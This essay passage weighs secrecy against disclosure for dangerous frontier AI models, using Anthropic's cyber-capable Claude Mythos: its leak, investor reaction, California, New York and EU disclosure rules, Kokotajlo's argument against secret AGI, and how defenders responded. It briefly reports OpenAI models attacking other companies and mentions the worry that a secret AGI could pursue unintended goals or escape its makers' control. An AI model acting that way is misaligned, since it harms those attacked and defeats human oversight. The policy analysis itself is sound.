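If publicity makes theft more likely, staying quiet helps a company only if it can keep the model secret. Anthropic kept Mythos secret for 30 days after its staff began using it, until Fortune reported on 26 March 2026 that the model existed.

### How Mythos became public

Anthropic prepared its web pages in a publishing system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the system could fetch unpublished files without logging in, according to Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (2026). Close to 3,000 files were exposed. Most seem to have been leftover images and logos, but one was a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos.

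The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). Anthropic closed the data store the day Fortune alerted it, blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing a model it considered "a step change". Two outside security researchers had separately found the material, so other people may have read it too.

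The leak is weaker evidence that secrecy fails than it looks. The draft blog post had headings and a publication date, which suggests that Anthropic already planned to announce the model. A company that meant to keep a model secret permanently would have had no such post to leak, but its employees would still have known about the model. Anthropic had also let some customers test Mythos.

The leaked draft was also a poor substitute for an announcement. Both attackers and defenders could learn from it that one company had a model far better at hacking than any other, but defenders had to wait 12 days for technical examples and advice.

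Investors reacted within a day. By the afternoon of 27 March, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had fallen more than 5%, and shares in Tenable 8.3%, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). The bank Berenberg called the sell-off harsh. VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide* (2026) reported that a fund of cybersecurity shares ended the day down 4.5%, though the wider market also fell. Software shares fell again on 9 April, after the official announcement, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026).

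Prices usually move on news, so many investors probably learned something new from the leak and more from the announcement. Officials of smaller states and criminals could read the same reports, so the leak probably drew some of the attention that critics blame on the announcement.

Other secrets have lasted longer. OpenAI has still not named the model that played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. The public mostly hears about the secrets that get out, so we can't tell from one leak how often companies fail to keep them. But this kind of mistake is becoming harder to get away with. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can now search exposed files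 and spot naming patterns a person might miss.

### When silence is the signal

Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany build a bomb. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, searched foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to a form of fission he had helped discover two years earlier. He found none, and the leading American physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

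The missing papers alerted Flyorov, an expert outside the intelligence services, but Stalin's government already knew of the work. Its spies in Britain had been reporting on plans for a bomb since the autumn of 1941, and it is unclear how much Flyorov's letter added.

Flyorov could interpret the silence because he knew what normal publication looked like. Outsiders can also track how often an AI company releases models and how much it publishes about them. If a company that normally releases a model every few months stops, but keeps buying computing power and hiring security staff, outsiders may guess that it is hiding something. For the first few months, the gap would look like ordinary development. It would also be harder to interpret than the missing physics papers, because a failed training run could explain it too.

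### What the law lets a company keep to itself

None of the main laws on advanced AI clearly requires a company to tell the public about a model that only its own staff use. But California's SB 53 makes it hard to quietly share a model with outsiders.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats reports to officials separately from publication. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The duty to publish begins when a company makes a model available to others. The company must then post a report giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments.

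The definition of deployment excludes access that a company gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That exception probably covers customers testing an early version, but it is hard to apply to fifty organisations using a finished model to find flaws in their own software. If Anthropic had run Project Glasswing under confidentiality agreements, it would probably still have had to publish a report. A company in California may therefore be able to keep its notice private only if it briefs outsiders without letting them use the model.

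A company could disclose much less in the report than Anthropic did in April. It may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security, though it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a company whose model mainly helped human hackers might have little to report as a catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't require a company to publish how many exploits its model wrote.

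Even if a company doesn't announce a model, SB 53 bans it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a reporter asks about a secret model, the company can decline to comment, but it would take a legal risk by calling a dangerous model harmless.

SB 53 is less useful for learning how often thieves succeed. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, if someone dies or is injured as a result. A theft that harms nobody doesn't seem to require a report.

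New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers will have to publish a report when they deploy a model. Large developers will also send a state office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states also expect large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, which they can do in general terms without revealing that a particular model exists.

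The European Union relies more on reports to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with those under the EU's AI Act, which go directly to regulators. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's most serious risks when they put it on the European market. They have to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken security. A research model that never leaves the company probably falls outside most of these duties.

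### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the company that builds it to hide it for months because it fears a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was safe, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely trust a system that was not pursuing the goals they intended. If the system turned out to be safe, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

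He used to believe that openness would start a race, and that whoever cut corners on safety might win it. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out whatever the American public knows. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

This reasoning may be right about China, as may David Lindner's suspicion that China had already breached Mythos, but neither is much of a guide to smaller states or criminal gangs. Kokotajlo accepts that his proposals would let "various bad actors" learn some things sooner, but argues that companies and governments tend to exaggerate this drawback. His case is also stronger for AGI than for Mythos, because outside experts can help find out whether a system will escape its makers' control, while the main danger from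 Mythos was what people might do with it.

Some of his proposals would have companies tell the public more, for example by publishing their best internal models' scores and their argument that those models are safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models a company uses internally. If each researcher had a one in 10,000 chance of letting in someone unauthorized over two weeks (the invented odds used earlier for Mythos), the chance of at least one such breach would be 63%. A company could adopt the publication proposals without taking this risk.

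In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on Schneier on Security the week after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked for more information about Mythos itself. He accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's flaw reports and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time. But Anthropic had not said how often the unfiltered model reported flaws that didn't exist.

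Schneier also worried about software that the fifty partners did not make, such as the code in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks. Mythos might do poorly on such software by itself but well when used by an attacker who knew the field. He wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for researchers, though not necessarily a general release.

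Publishing a high rate of false alarms would make a model less attractive to steal, because it would suggest that thieves needed skilled people to check the model's work. A low rate would make the model more attractive, and companies left to choose would tend to publish the rate when it was low.

### What defenders did with the warning

In illustrative calculations based on Commey's model, announcing was the better choice only if publicity made defenders move faster. The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 clearly got defenders' attention. Within hours, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to a meeting to warn them about the model. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting with major lenders the next day. Later that month India's finance minister met banks and officials, and Japanese banks and regulators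 agreed to form a working group.

Many of the institutions at these meetings had no access to the model, so a private programme for Anthropic's partners would not have reached them directly. Bessent and Powell could have called the same meeting after a confidential briefing, but it would have been hard to warn banks in several countries without the news getting out.

Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in Firefox within about two weeks of the announcement, and Anthropic said the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. These results came from using Mythos rather than from a meeting, so a secret programme with the same partners could have produced them too. Anthropic said the main delay was now in checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. According to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, as of September only 10% of the flaws Mythos had found had been reported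 to anyone who could act on them, and less than 1% had been repaired.

If Garrity is right, the warning got a response from boards and regulators much faster than it got code repaired. Repairs depend on a limited number of people who can verify a report and rewrite the code, and an alarmed bank can't quickly produce more of them. Repairs might have been even slower without the publicity, but nobody has measured that.

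Keeping quiet about a dangerous capability does not always prevent its theft, and can leave defenders very little time to respond. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that most experts believe came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), as Nolan recalls in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool. Two attacks that used EternalBlue, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, still did enormous damage, largely because many organisations had not installed the fix.

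A company can warn the most important defenders privately, but how well this works depends on whom it includes, and defenders who don't know that the programme exists can't ask to join. Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants. Two weeks after the announcement, though, CISA still couldn't use Mythos, while some other government agencies could, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

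Another reply is that disclosure speeds up rivals, as Kokotajlo once believed. The French company Mistral began developing its own model after Anthropic left European banks out of the Mythos programme, and it might not have done so if nobody had heard of Mythos. OpenAI probably needed no prompting. Three days after the announcement, Nolan wrote that OpenAI was reportedly already preparing a model that could match Mythos at hacking. The rivals furthest behind seem to have had the most to learn from the announcement, as did the attackers furthest behind.

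### Penalties for speaking up

Governments can make silence more attractive by punishing companies that disclose. The June export controls raised this worry because they applied to a company that had been warning officials about such models. If the company that reports the most danger also faces the most restrictions, its competitors have a reason to report less, or to avoid running tests whose results they would have to report. Kokotajlo already expects secrecy partly because companies fear a shutdown.

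OpenAI warned the public about Astra less than two months later, which suggests that the controls did not stop every company from speaking up. But its models had just attacked another company, so it may have had little choice. If a company did keep quiet because of the controls, there would be no public evidence of it. Officials could make silence less tempting by treating companies that report a danger more leniently than companies that are caught hiding one.

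### Between silence and a full announcement

Private briefings before an announcement give attackers no information as long as everyone keeps the secret, but the briefings on Mythos soon reached the press. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Without the leak three days earlier, which gave reporters a name to ask about, the briefings might have stayed private for longer. Still, briefings seem better suited to a delay of weeks than one of months. Defenders who aren't briefed, including most hospitals, small banks and volunteer programmers, lose that time to prepare. They lose less if the company briefs regulators and others who can prepare advice to publish on the day of the announcement.

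A company could also warn that AI will soon write exploits cheaply and that software makers must issue fixes faster, without naming its own model. Attackers would learn about the coming capability but not which company had it. However, few companies can build such a model, and journalists would try to identify the one responsible. The Axios article opened with a general warning about several companies' models and named Mythos in the next paragraph.

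Defenders would lose evidence, since a security chief would struggle to justify more staff with only a vague warning. A government body that had tested the model could make the warning more convincing. AISI, for example, could have published its results on Mythos without saying whose model it was.

If a company announced a dangerous model but delayed the details, people would know it had the model but would find it harder to judge how much the model is worth. Anthropic did some of this in April, when it held back most of the flaws and promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It could also have held back its partners' names with little harm to defenders, but holding back the test results would have made its warning less convincing. A company could limit that effect by giving the results to regulators and independent testers immediately and publishing them later.

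If a company secures its model before announcing it, attackers learn as much from the announcement as they would have earlier, but by then the model is harder to steal. OpenAI, by contrast, announced Astra while it was still tightening security. Waiting does give defenders outside the company's programme less time to prepare. If rivals are 6 to 12 months behind, a month spent on security uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of that time. The company should therefore set itself a deadline, because if it waited until the model was completely safe from the best-funded states, it might never announce it.

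Any company that delays an announcement also needs a warning it can publish at short notice. When the Mythos drafts leaked, Anthropic gave Fortune a few sentences about a model with "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity, and defenders had little else to work with until April.
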